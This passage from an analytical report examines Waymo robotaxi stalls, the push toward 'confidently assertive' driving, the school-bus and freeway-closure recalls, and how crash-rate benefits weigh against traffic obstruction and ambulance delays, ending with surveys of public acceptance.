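In the June version, the duty to report fleetwide failures would have covered any event that could affect multiple cars running the same software, wherever the cars were. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance also warned that notices about minor incidents could overload emergency officials and keep them from other work.

The final law is much narrower. It requires a report only when a fault immobilizes, or is likely to immobilize, a "substantial number" of a company's cars within one local jurisdiction. It doesn't define "substantial", so a cautious company might report five stuck cars while another might wait until it had fifty.

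The burden also depends on the form of the notice. During the blackout, an automatically updated map of stalled cars could have saved dispatchers many of their calls to Waymo, whereas a separate phone call for each car would have added to their workload. The DMV could require a common electronic format so that dispatchers in a city with several robotaxi companies don't have to watch several systems.

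### Is 30 minutes too long for an ambulance?

For a patient in cardiac arrest, 30 minutes is far too long. Even a blockage of less than three minutes, like the one in Austin, could affect whether the patient survives, yet it would be well within the limit.

The 30-minute limit marks only when the larger penalty becomes possible. A company must send a technician immediately and can owe up to $5,000 if it doesn't. But the 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, which may be well after the car stopped, and a court may excuse delays that the company could not control.

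The penalties are also small for a large company. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the blackout. If the law had applied and all three had exceeded the limit, the larger penalties would have totaled at most $30,000. A DMV restriction on the fleet would probably cost Waymo much more.

Technicians can rarely reach a car within three minutes, so shortening the limit that far would not work for them. The law could instead require the company to move the car, or enable an officer to drive it, within three minutes of being asked. This is probably achievable when the controls still work, since the officer in Austin parked the car about a minute and a half after reaching it.

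## What happened when robotaxis were made less hesitant

A company needs fewer technicians to clear stalled cars if its cars hesitate less. Waymo confirmed in December 2025 that it had been working to make its robotaxis less hesitant. That fall they had also begun driving past stopped school buses, and a year later one tried to get around a police traffic break on a freeway. The bolder driving was partly responsible for the school bus errors, but for most of the other cases there is too little evidence to tell whether it was a cause.

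### "Confidently assertive" driving

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

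Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. A person would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. This should prevent some of the stalls that happen when planning software rejects every possible path.

Bindley also collected accounts from people in the city. One driver saw two Waymos change lanes at the same moment in a two-lane tunnel in September 2025. A pedestrian said that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. At a four-way stop, another Waymo went at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. A passenger with nearly 3,000 minutes of rides had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now found Waymos as good as Uber drivers at getting through downtown. electrive's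 *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) relays similar reports from the German magazine Spiegel that Waymos hesitate for less time, pass more closely and overtake more quickly.

These accounts are consistent with each other and with what Waymo says it was trying to do. But they are anecdotes, and news stories are more likely to feature people who have seen a strange maneuver than people who have seen nothing unusual.

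Some coverage went beyond the evidence. In KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with Bindley, the host attributed abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and risky maneuvers to the change in programming. Waymo had confirmed the policy but not that it caused any violations, and Ludwick had declined to discuss specific ones.

### Moving the threshold or improving the system

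Engineers can make a car stop less often by raising its braking threshold, which reduces needless stops but increases missed dangers. They can also improve its perception or prediction, which can reduce both.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the software gives every situation a danger score and stops the car when the score is above a cutoff. The scores of harmless situations follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those of dangerous situations follow one centered on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Better software moves the two curves farther apart.

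| System | Center of the dangerous scores | Cutoff | Harmless situations in which the car stops | Dangerous situations in which it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Same software, higher cutoff | 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Better software | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Better software, still higher cutoff | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% |

Every other row has fewer needless stops than the cautious system, so a company that reports only that its cars stall less often has not shown which change it made. The last row is the easiest to misread because the company could truthfully say that its software had improved, even though its cars now missed almost three times as many dangers as the cautious system did.

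Uber's suppression of braking before the Tempe crash was close to a pure threshold change, because it delayed the response without improving detection. Waymo's update after the San Francisco blackout gives cars better information by telling them that an area has lost power. Ludwick's double yellow line is a third kind of change, in which the designers have allowed a path they used to forbid, and the added risk depends on how well the car can detect oncoming traffic.

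An update can also improve prediction on average but worsen it in one rare situation, which software engineers call a regression. Errors concentrated in one kind of situation would suggest a regression rather than a higher threshold for stopping, which should make the car miss more dangers in many kinds of situations at once.

### Why the cars passed school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On October 17, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

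*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, gives the company's explanation. Waymo's ADS has features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the ADS could wrongly determine that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

These features already existed, but Waymo says the behavior appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September and which changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. By that account, the immediate cause was a regression in prediction. Nobody had raised the general threshold for stopping, but the bad prediction made the car move only because Waymo had also built in a rule against obstructing buses.

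After the fix, the ADS no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus displaying its signals.

The release may also have included other changes that made the cars bolder, which could help explain the lane changes in the tunnel. Those happened in the same month that the release reached most of the fleet. The recall report doesn't mention any other changes, but Waymo had an interest in describing the defect narrowly.

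### Whether the violations continued

Waymo's engineers identified the behavior in October 2025, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. It reported no collisions.

Austin's school district had by then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Transport Topics reported the district's complaint that five of the violations happened after Waymo's November 5 letter about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the fix. On November 24, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during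 pickup and drop-off (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The published counts measure different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 12 citations | Those Waymo linked to the software behavior, September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| 19 violations | Austin school district, up to its letter of November 2025 |
| 6 violations | Public schools in Atlanta |
| 8 citations | Austin citations that NHTSA listed in November 2026 |
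| Confidential | NHTSA's total |

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, citing the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

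The violations continued after the fix. At least 14 of Austin's 19 came before Waymo had finished installing it, and if NHTSA's total includes those 14, the majority that came afterward must number at least 15. The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the following year had roughly four times as many school weeks as that period. If the fix had halved the weekly rate and NHTSA had counted for the whole year, two-thirds of the incidents would still have come afterward. Waymo's reply is also limited, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it.

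At least one later case had a different cause, a wrong answer from remote assistance, as the section on stalls mentioned. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on January 12, 2026. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other cars passed the bus before an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

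Assertiveness does not explain this case, because the car stopped and asked for help. With better perception, it would not have needed to ask. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the public record gives no cause for most of the other incidents after the fix.

### The U-turn in San Bruno

One night in September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn despite a no-U-turn sign. They turned on their lights, and the car pulled over. Bindley reports that a Waymo representative apologized through the car's speaker and said the company would look into it.

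Waymo has given no public explanation that settles the cause. The ADS may have missed the sign, its map may have lacked the restriction, or the planner may have treated the rule as one it could break. Only the last would fit a deliberate move toward bolder driving. The timing also fits such a move, but one illegal turn is weak evidence, and cautious software with a wrong map would have made the same turn.

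### The traffic break and closed freeway lanes

In early November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind its patrol cars on northbound Interstate 280 while it cleared debris. A driverless Waymo edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap. The Waymo then stayed in line. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) says the video shows the Waymo using its turn signal at one point. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) dates the incident to November 6, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it the following week.

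Neither Potter nor Maxwell reports an explanation from Waymo. The most likely one is that the ADS detected the patrol cars but did not recognize that they were closing the road. Software that cannot recognize a traffic break would treat a gap beside slow vehicles as a chance to pass. A greater willingness to pass could have made the attempt more likely, but a more hesitant car that also failed to recognize the traffic break might have made the same attempt later.

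Waymo's next recall supports this reading. Hogan reports that on November 20 the company recalled its software over its handling of closed freeway lanes and intersections that police or city workers control by hand. In both situations, people at the scene override the normal rules.

KQED reported that three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame the same week as the traffic break. Similar incidents on May 18 had already led to restrictions and corrective action. A passenger whose car entered a work zone on the same highway that month said it "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). The DMV cited both the closures and the traffic break when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo then itself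 paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The problem returned after a fix, which is modest evidence that a simple threshold change didn't cause it, since a company can restore an old setting quickly. Still, the cars might have recognized the cones and found a path through them that scored as safe. Without the logs, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the cars failed to recognize a closure or recognized it and drove through anyway.

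Another recall is closer to a threshold error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted that May, says that on faster roads a Waymo "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The car detected the danger but responded too weakly. A designer could have had good reason to avoid full stops on fast roads, where a needless stop is more dangerous, but nothing links this defect to the push for assertive driving.

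### The data that would settle it

Waymo has at least some of the necessary figures, but its recall report doesn't include them. Its engineers found the school-bus defect while analyzing "increased rates" of its cars passing buses, and its safety board reviewed how often human drivers do the same before deciding on a recall.

When he announced the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That comparison gives little evidence of whether one software release was safer than the one before it.

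Parking tickets are one public data series that covers the time before and after the change. Maxwell reports 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 in 2026 through July 19. The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 144 in 2026. But the fleet was also growing, and tickets are issued for where a car stops, so they don't measure how hesitantly it drives.

Testing the effect of an update would require a company to publish the date each group of cars received it and the group's mileage by city and road type. The company would also have to report crashes, hard braking, and stalls with their durations, including the short stalls that California's reports leave out. For errors of too little caution, it would have to report rates per opportunity, such as the share of stopped school buses the cars encountered that they passed.

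Counting crashes alone would take too long to show whether a software update had made them more frequent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent rise at the 5 percent significance level, a company needs about 430 events before the update and the same mileage after it. If a fleet driving 6 million miles a week had one crash per million miles (an invented rate), each period would last about 72 weeks, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then. If the cars braked hard once every 10,000 miles, detecting a 20 percent rise in hard braking would take only five days of driving before the update and five after.

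The cleanest way to measure the effect of Waymo's school-bus fix is to compare cars with and without it during its gradual rollout. From November 5 to 17, 2025, some Waymos had the fix and others did not, presumably in the same cities on the same days. Citations are too rare to compare the two groups, because 12 in 51 days works out to about three during the rollout. Waymo would have to use its own logs of every stopped school bus its cars met.

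In his December 2025 essay, Smith asked Waymo to explain what had happened in incidents such as the school-bus violations, what it did not yet know, and when it had put its remedies in place. The recall report gives some of this information for one defect. Outside researchers could also measure some of the change without Waymo's help, for example by repeating the January 2023 helicopter filming in Phoenix to see whether the cars now start sooner and follow more closely.

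## Weighing fewer crashes against obstruction and delay

The effect of a single software update is hard to measure, but Waymo's overall crash record is well documented and good. Supporters of robotaxis argue that cities should therefore tolerate some blocked lanes. Whether they are right depends on how much injury the cars prevent and whether blocking lanes helps prevent it.

### Crashes per mile

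The largest comparison, Waymo's own *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
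|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts were calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals include only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human crash rate, so they are somewhat too narrow.

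The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which auto insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read reports that robotaxi companies had filed with NHTSA on 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met that standard, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 percent interval 60 to 75). The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (68 to 89).

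The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco. (Austin's rate was 3 percent higher, based on two crashes.) Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain San Francisco's figure, and the data are consistent with this. About 53 percent of police-recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, probably because many minor crashes in San Francisco went unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate.

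### Are cautious cars hit from behind more often?

Teoh and colleagues also compare rear-end crashes per mile, a comparison missing from the older California data. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often, but the uncertainty interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more. Based on these 13 crashes, needless braking does not appear to have caused Waymo's cars to be hit from behind more often than human-driven ones.

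Waymo's newer figures look less favorable. Its cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, whether striking or struck, where human drivers would have had 169. That is a 48 percent reduction, compared with 96 percent for crashes between vehicles at intersections. If Waymo's cars still hardly ever hit the vehicle ahead, they were hit from behind in roughly 80 of the 88 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 85 crashes of that kind. Some of these crashes are unavoidable, but needless braking would cause more of them, and Waymo's advantage here is small.

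*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data and can cover every company. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers did both about equally often. Frequent hard braking could also produce this ratio by getting driverless cars hit more often. Jang finds no sign of that, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were not stationary unusually often. This is weak evidence, because a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there is often still moving when it is hit from behind.

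Liability insurance claims can also miss crashes in which an automated vehicle is hit from behind, because the claim usually goes to the insurer of the driver behind. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with newer cars that have automatic emergency braking and similar aids, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, according to Waymo (2024). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the advantage over both groups as statistically significant.

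### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's benchmark starts with the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes on roads other than freeways, divided by the miles people drove on those roads. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the crash rate instead of the crashed-vehicle rate makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

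Waymo then makes two reasonable adjustments that greatly affect the result. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figures because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. For San Francisco, Waymo calculates 6.71 injury crashes per million human miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who made neither adjustment and used the whole urban area including Oakland, calculate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes raises Waymo's figure by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the difference between dense city streets and the wider region.

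Waymo's injury rate is 55 percent lower than the human rate even in a deliberately harsh comparison. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles includes every alleged injury, while the human rate of 1.49 is the unadjusted figure for all the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark, but only a much larger error would eliminate it.

Waymo's cars and human drivers still differ in the roads and hours they drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and neither benchmark adjusts for time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA calls that standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that exceeding it does not make a car "safe".

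Empty cars complicate injury comparisons, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Jang attributes about 42 percent of the apparent difference in crash severity to this. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. If their crashes had injured people as often as those of occupied Waymos, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 81 to about 74 percent. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by about as much as injuries.

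Empty miles also reduce a robotaxi's safety advantage per passenger trip. If half of its miles are empty and it replaces trips in private cars, it has about 64 percent fewer injury crashes per trip, instead of 82 percent fewer. Waymo argues that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80 percent before its service caused a net increase in crashes. The threshold is higher on Waymo's own figures, since crashes would increase only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each human-driven mile.

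Waymo has not driven enough miles to show whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had been involved in only two, chance could explain the difference. This is why Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately.

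The comparison also leaves out some harm that stopped cars cause. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its car, so it does not count a crash in which a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist. Crash data also omit harm to patients whose ambulances arrive late because a stopped car was in the way.

The figures also don't cover other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage reported to the state to compare companies in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, though Cruise had by then reported well under a million driverless miles.

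### The argument for tolerating obstruction

The argument is roughly that robotaxis injure fewer people per mile, and that this requires some obstruction. On this view, injuries and lost time can be compared on one scale, and the reduction in injuries outweighs the lost time. The people who lose time have no special complaint, because they are safer too.

The safety claim holds up for Waymo on surface streets, for injuries. It is unproven for deaths, for freeways and for most other companies.

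There is much less support for the idea that robotaxis must obstruct traffic to reduce crashes. Some caution, such as yielding early and keeping a longer gap, does prevent injuries. But Waymo's largest reductions are in intersection crashes and crashes involving no other vehicle, and waiting six minutes for a remote assistant prevents few of either. As the previous section showed, better software can reduce both needless stops and missed dangers. If the benefits outweigh the harms overall, that is a reason to allow robotaxis, but their stalls should still be fixed.

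Some people will refuse to measure injuries and delays on one scale, because no number of drivers arriving two minutes late seems as bad as a broken spine. That objection mostly favors robotaxis, since they prevent injuries but cause small delays. It doesn't favor them when the delayed vehicle is an ambulance, because that delay can also cause serious harm.

### How much delay would cancel the benefit?

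When governments decide whether to build a road, they convert both travel time and injuries to money. The US Department of Transportation's guidance for these decisions assigns about $13.2 million to a death, $1.25 million to a serious injury, $118,000 to a possible injury and $21 to an hour of one person's travel, in 2023 dollars.

Waymo's figures imply about 0.2 fewer crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, and 2.9 fewer with lesser injuries. Counting one injured person per crash, no deaths, and every lesser injury at the lowest value, the benefit per million miles is

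0.2 × $1,250,000 + 2.9 × $118,000 ≈ $600,000.

With 1.5 people in each car, a vehicle-hour of delay costs about $32. Delay would therefore have to reach about 19,000 vehicle-hours per million miles to offset the benefit of the injuries avoided. A 20-minute blockage of the two-lane example street from the section on traffic delay causes 25 vehicle-hours of delay.

| Injuries avoided | Value per million miles | Break-even delay, vehicle-hours per million miles | Break-even rate of 20-minute blockages | Break-even rate of deaths from delay |
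|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures, all injuries | $600,000 | 19,000 | One per 1,300 miles | One per 22 million miles |
| Waymo's figures, serious injury or death only | $250,000 | 8,000 | One per 3,100 miles | One per 53 million miles |
| Teoh and colleagues' figures, every injury at the lowest value | $140,000 | 4,500 | One per 5,600 miles | One per 90 million miles |

In late 2026 an average Waymo drove about 1,300 miles a week. To cancel the benefit in the first row, every car in the fleet would have to block a busy street for 20 minutes once a week. To cancel the benefit in the last row, every car would have to do so about once a month. Waymo does not publish the true rate, but if it were near that high, San Francisco would have more than a thousand such blockages a week.

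Even the December 2025 blackout looks small on this scale. With the invented durations used earlier, that night's stops caused about 6,700 vehicle-hours of delay, which the fleet of late 2026 offsets in less than half a day of driving. If queues spilling into other junctions made the delay ten times as high, offsetting it would take about four days.

Crashes also block lanes, so part of the comparison can be made without putting a monetary value on injuries. Waymo's cars had 2.8 fewer police-reportable crashes per million miles in the IIHS study. If each of those crashes would have closed a lane of the example street for 30 minutes (an invented figure), avoiding them saves about 155 vehicle-hours of delay per million miles. A fleet with fewer than six 20-minute stalls per million miles would then reduce total delay as well as injuries. It is unknown whether any fleet meets that standard.

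### When a blocked ambulance costs a life

One death, valued at $13.2 million, is equivalent to more than 400,000 vehicle-hours of ordinary delay, or to the value of the injuries that Waymo's cars avoid in 22 million miles. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in less than four weeks, but a new service with 50 cars would take more than six years.

At 6 million miles a week, the break-even rate is about 14 deaths a year in the first row and three or four in the last. Only deaths beyond those that human drivers cause by blocking ambulances should count. None of the cases described earlier establishes such a death.

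A three-minute delay lowers a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by an estimated 21 to 30 percentage points, so it would take roughly 50 to 70 such delays a year to cause 14 expected deaths. Somebody would probably notice that many. In the last row, it would take only about 12 to 17, spread over 15 cities that mostly do not count them. The total very likely favors the robotaxis. On the pessimistic figures, the missing data on ambulance delays could change that conclusion, but ordinary traffic jams almost certainly could not.

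### Who has a complaint?

The people whom robotaxis delay also benefit from fewer crashes. Waymo's figures include 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 56 fewer that injured cyclists, and bus passengers walk for part of their trip. For someone who loses five minutes a month, the added safety is probably worth the delay.

Preventing crashes elsewhere is a poor justification to offer a patient in a blocked ambulance, who bears a large loss for other people's benefit without having agreed to it. The patient's complaint is strongest when the company could have prevented the loss cheaply. Clearing the example street in 10 minutes instead of 20 saves about $600 of other people's time, which is often enough to pay for keeping a technician nearby. A company that saves this money and leaves people waiting in the queue can't use the crashes it prevented elsewhere as an excuse.

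### Failures that strike the whole fleet

Averages per mile are of little use for judging rare events, such as an earthquake, that could disable hundreds of cars at once. Koopman and Cummings raised this problem after the San Francisco blackout and wanted additional permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size, according to a wire report in Insurance Journal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an earthquake strikes once in 30 years, robotaxis block streets across the city, and 50 people die because crews cannot reach them. That averages fewer than two deaths a year, well below the 14 that would cancel the benefit in the first row. The blocked streets would have to cause more than 400 deaths in one earthquake to cancel it.

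That arithmetic is less reassuring than it looks because, on the pessimistic figures, about 100 deaths would be enough to offset the benefit of fewer crashes. Nobody knows the actual number of deaths, and ordinary driving can't reveal it, since Waymo's 271.3 million miles include no major earthquake. Harm may also grow faster than the fleet. A fire engine can take the next street when one car blocks its way, but enough stalled cars may leave no street open.

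The objection is a convincing argument for conditions on large fleets, such as a tested way for every car to clear the road without a network connection. Removing robotaxis altogether is harder to justify, since it would immediately bring back the everyday injuries in order to avoid a disaster that better preparation might prevent.

### The cost of waiting

Limiting robotaxi service also hurts people. Waymo estimated that at 4 million miles a week its cars prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. At 6 million miles a week they would prevent about one every six days, so suspending the whole service for a month would lead to about five more such crashes if average human drivers covered the same miles. Some passengers would take a bus instead, so the increase would be smaller.

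The best-known version of this argument is the RAND Corporation's *The Enemy of Good*, which modeled a choice between deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, earlier deployment prevented more harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway-safety offices, similarly complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths human drivers cause. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he said that data over millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video".

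Adkins is right about crashes, but the data he has in mind leave out obstruction, and sometimes a video is the only record of it. RAND's argument is about waiting for nearly perfect cars, which hardly anyone in the dispute over stalls is asking for. Sending technicians, reserving remote staff for emergencies or keeping cars away from a fireworks show takes weeks or months and reduces driving only slightly. Expanding too early can also cause delays. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs.

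## How the public judges hesitation and error

Despite Waymo's good crash record, 71 percent of the 5,119 US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in February 2026 said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, according to *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026). This is weak evidence of how people judge stalls, because someone who would never ride in a robotaxi may not mind driving behind one, and a regular passenger may be furious when one blocks his street.

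### Five kinds of tolerance

"Acceptance" of automated cars can mean at least five things: willingness to ride in one, willingness to share the road with one, how much people blame the car after a crash, how much they mind the delays it causes, and how strictly they want governments to regulate it. The risks and benefits differ in each case. A passenger risks her safety but gets a trip, a driver stuck behind a stalled car loses time and gets nothing, and someone judging a crash afterward risks nothing.

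*America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports on a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 72 percent of people who had ridden in an automated car felt comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. But three-quarters of all respondents wanted communities to have a say in how transportation uses AI, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders did. Growing ridership is therefore no sign that demands for regulation will fade. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about fully operational driverless taxis, found that about 66 percent of travelers agreed that the taxis were safe and more than 78 percent wanted regulation to ensure their safety.

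People can judge driverless cars differently on safety from crashes and safety from other people. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in which only 9 percent considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any mode of transport in the survey. But 23 percent considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 percent for Uber or Lyft rides with a driver.

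Respondents to Batur and Pendyala's survey were about as comfortable riding in an automated car as sharing the road with one. Twenty-five percent felt comfortable riding alone in one, 22 percent walking or cycling near one, and 25 percent driving alongside one. Many respondents could still accept one of these situations but not another, because the overall percentages don't show how individual answers overlap.

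### How much safer than a human driver?

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a car or driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. In their largest experiment, with 1,925 online workers, half the participants answered about a self-driving car and half about a human ride-service driver. On average, they wanted the self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and the human driver to be safer than 68 percent. The gap is about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

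People overrate their own driving, but this probably isn't the main reason they demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. In a separate survey of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of US drivers. Shariff and colleagues told half of the online workers about this bias. Those workers then rated themselves 12 percentile points lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not measurably change.

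In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent inferred how safe people need self-driving cars to be from how they rated specific risks. They asked 1,048 people in China and South Korea how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one road death a year per 10,000 people. Some participants rated risks from human drivers and others rated risks from self-driving cars. They calculated that self-driving cars would need to be 4.7 times as safe as human drivers in China, and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea, for people to find the risk of death equally acceptable. For injuries the ratios were lower, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

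In a follow-up, 273 South Korean students imagined taking a taxi that was as safe as the average human driver. On a 10-point scale, their willingness to ride averaged 6.1 with a human driver and 4.6 without one, and whether the taxi had a driver explained about 9 percent of the variation. Their acceptance of the trip's risk differed less, averaging 4.6 with a driver and 4.0 without one, and the driver's presence explained about 2 percent of the variation. Lower trust helped to explain both gaps, but fear and dread helped to explain only the gap in willingness to ride. When another 120 students imagined a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, neither difference was still statistically significant, although students still felt more fear about riding without a driver.

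Waymo's cars have roughly one-fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, so on injuries they already meet the standard these participants implied. Most Americans still don't want to ride in them. They may not know the record or may not believe it, and some do not care. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* cites a US survey in which 42 percent would refuse a self-driving taxi even if assured it was completely safe. Better statistics may earn less trust than Axios (2026) suggested when it called the result of the insurance institute's July study of Waymo "a key milestone for earning public trust".

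The standards people give in answer to hypothetical questions also predict their behavior poorly. South Koreans keep driving even though their country's rate of road deaths was more than eight times what half of the participants there called acceptable for human drivers.

### Blame for the same crash

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports an experiment in which 198 people each read six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. Some read about a human driver and others about a machine. Participants blamed the machine more for the same mistakes, but the difference was small, accounting for roughly 3 percent of the variation between participants.

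The result can reverse when a human and a machine share control. In the scenarios in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), either the human or the machine drove, and the other could intervene. When both made a mistake, people consistently blamed the machine less than the human. This finding applies better to a Level 2 car than to a robotaxi, which has no human driver to blame.

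Remote assistance falls between human and automated driving. In the Austin school-bus case, for example, the software relied on a remote assistant's wrong answer. The shared-control experiments suggest that people might blame the assistant more than the software, but this is uncertain because no study has tested it with remote staff.

All of these experiments concern crashes or deaths, so they don't show whether a robotaxi that blocks a street for 10 minutes draws more blame than a delivery driver who does the same.

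### Reactions to slow, hesitant and abrupt cars

**Very few studies test hesitation itself.** Most of the evidence consists of complaints, videos, and experiments on related behavior.

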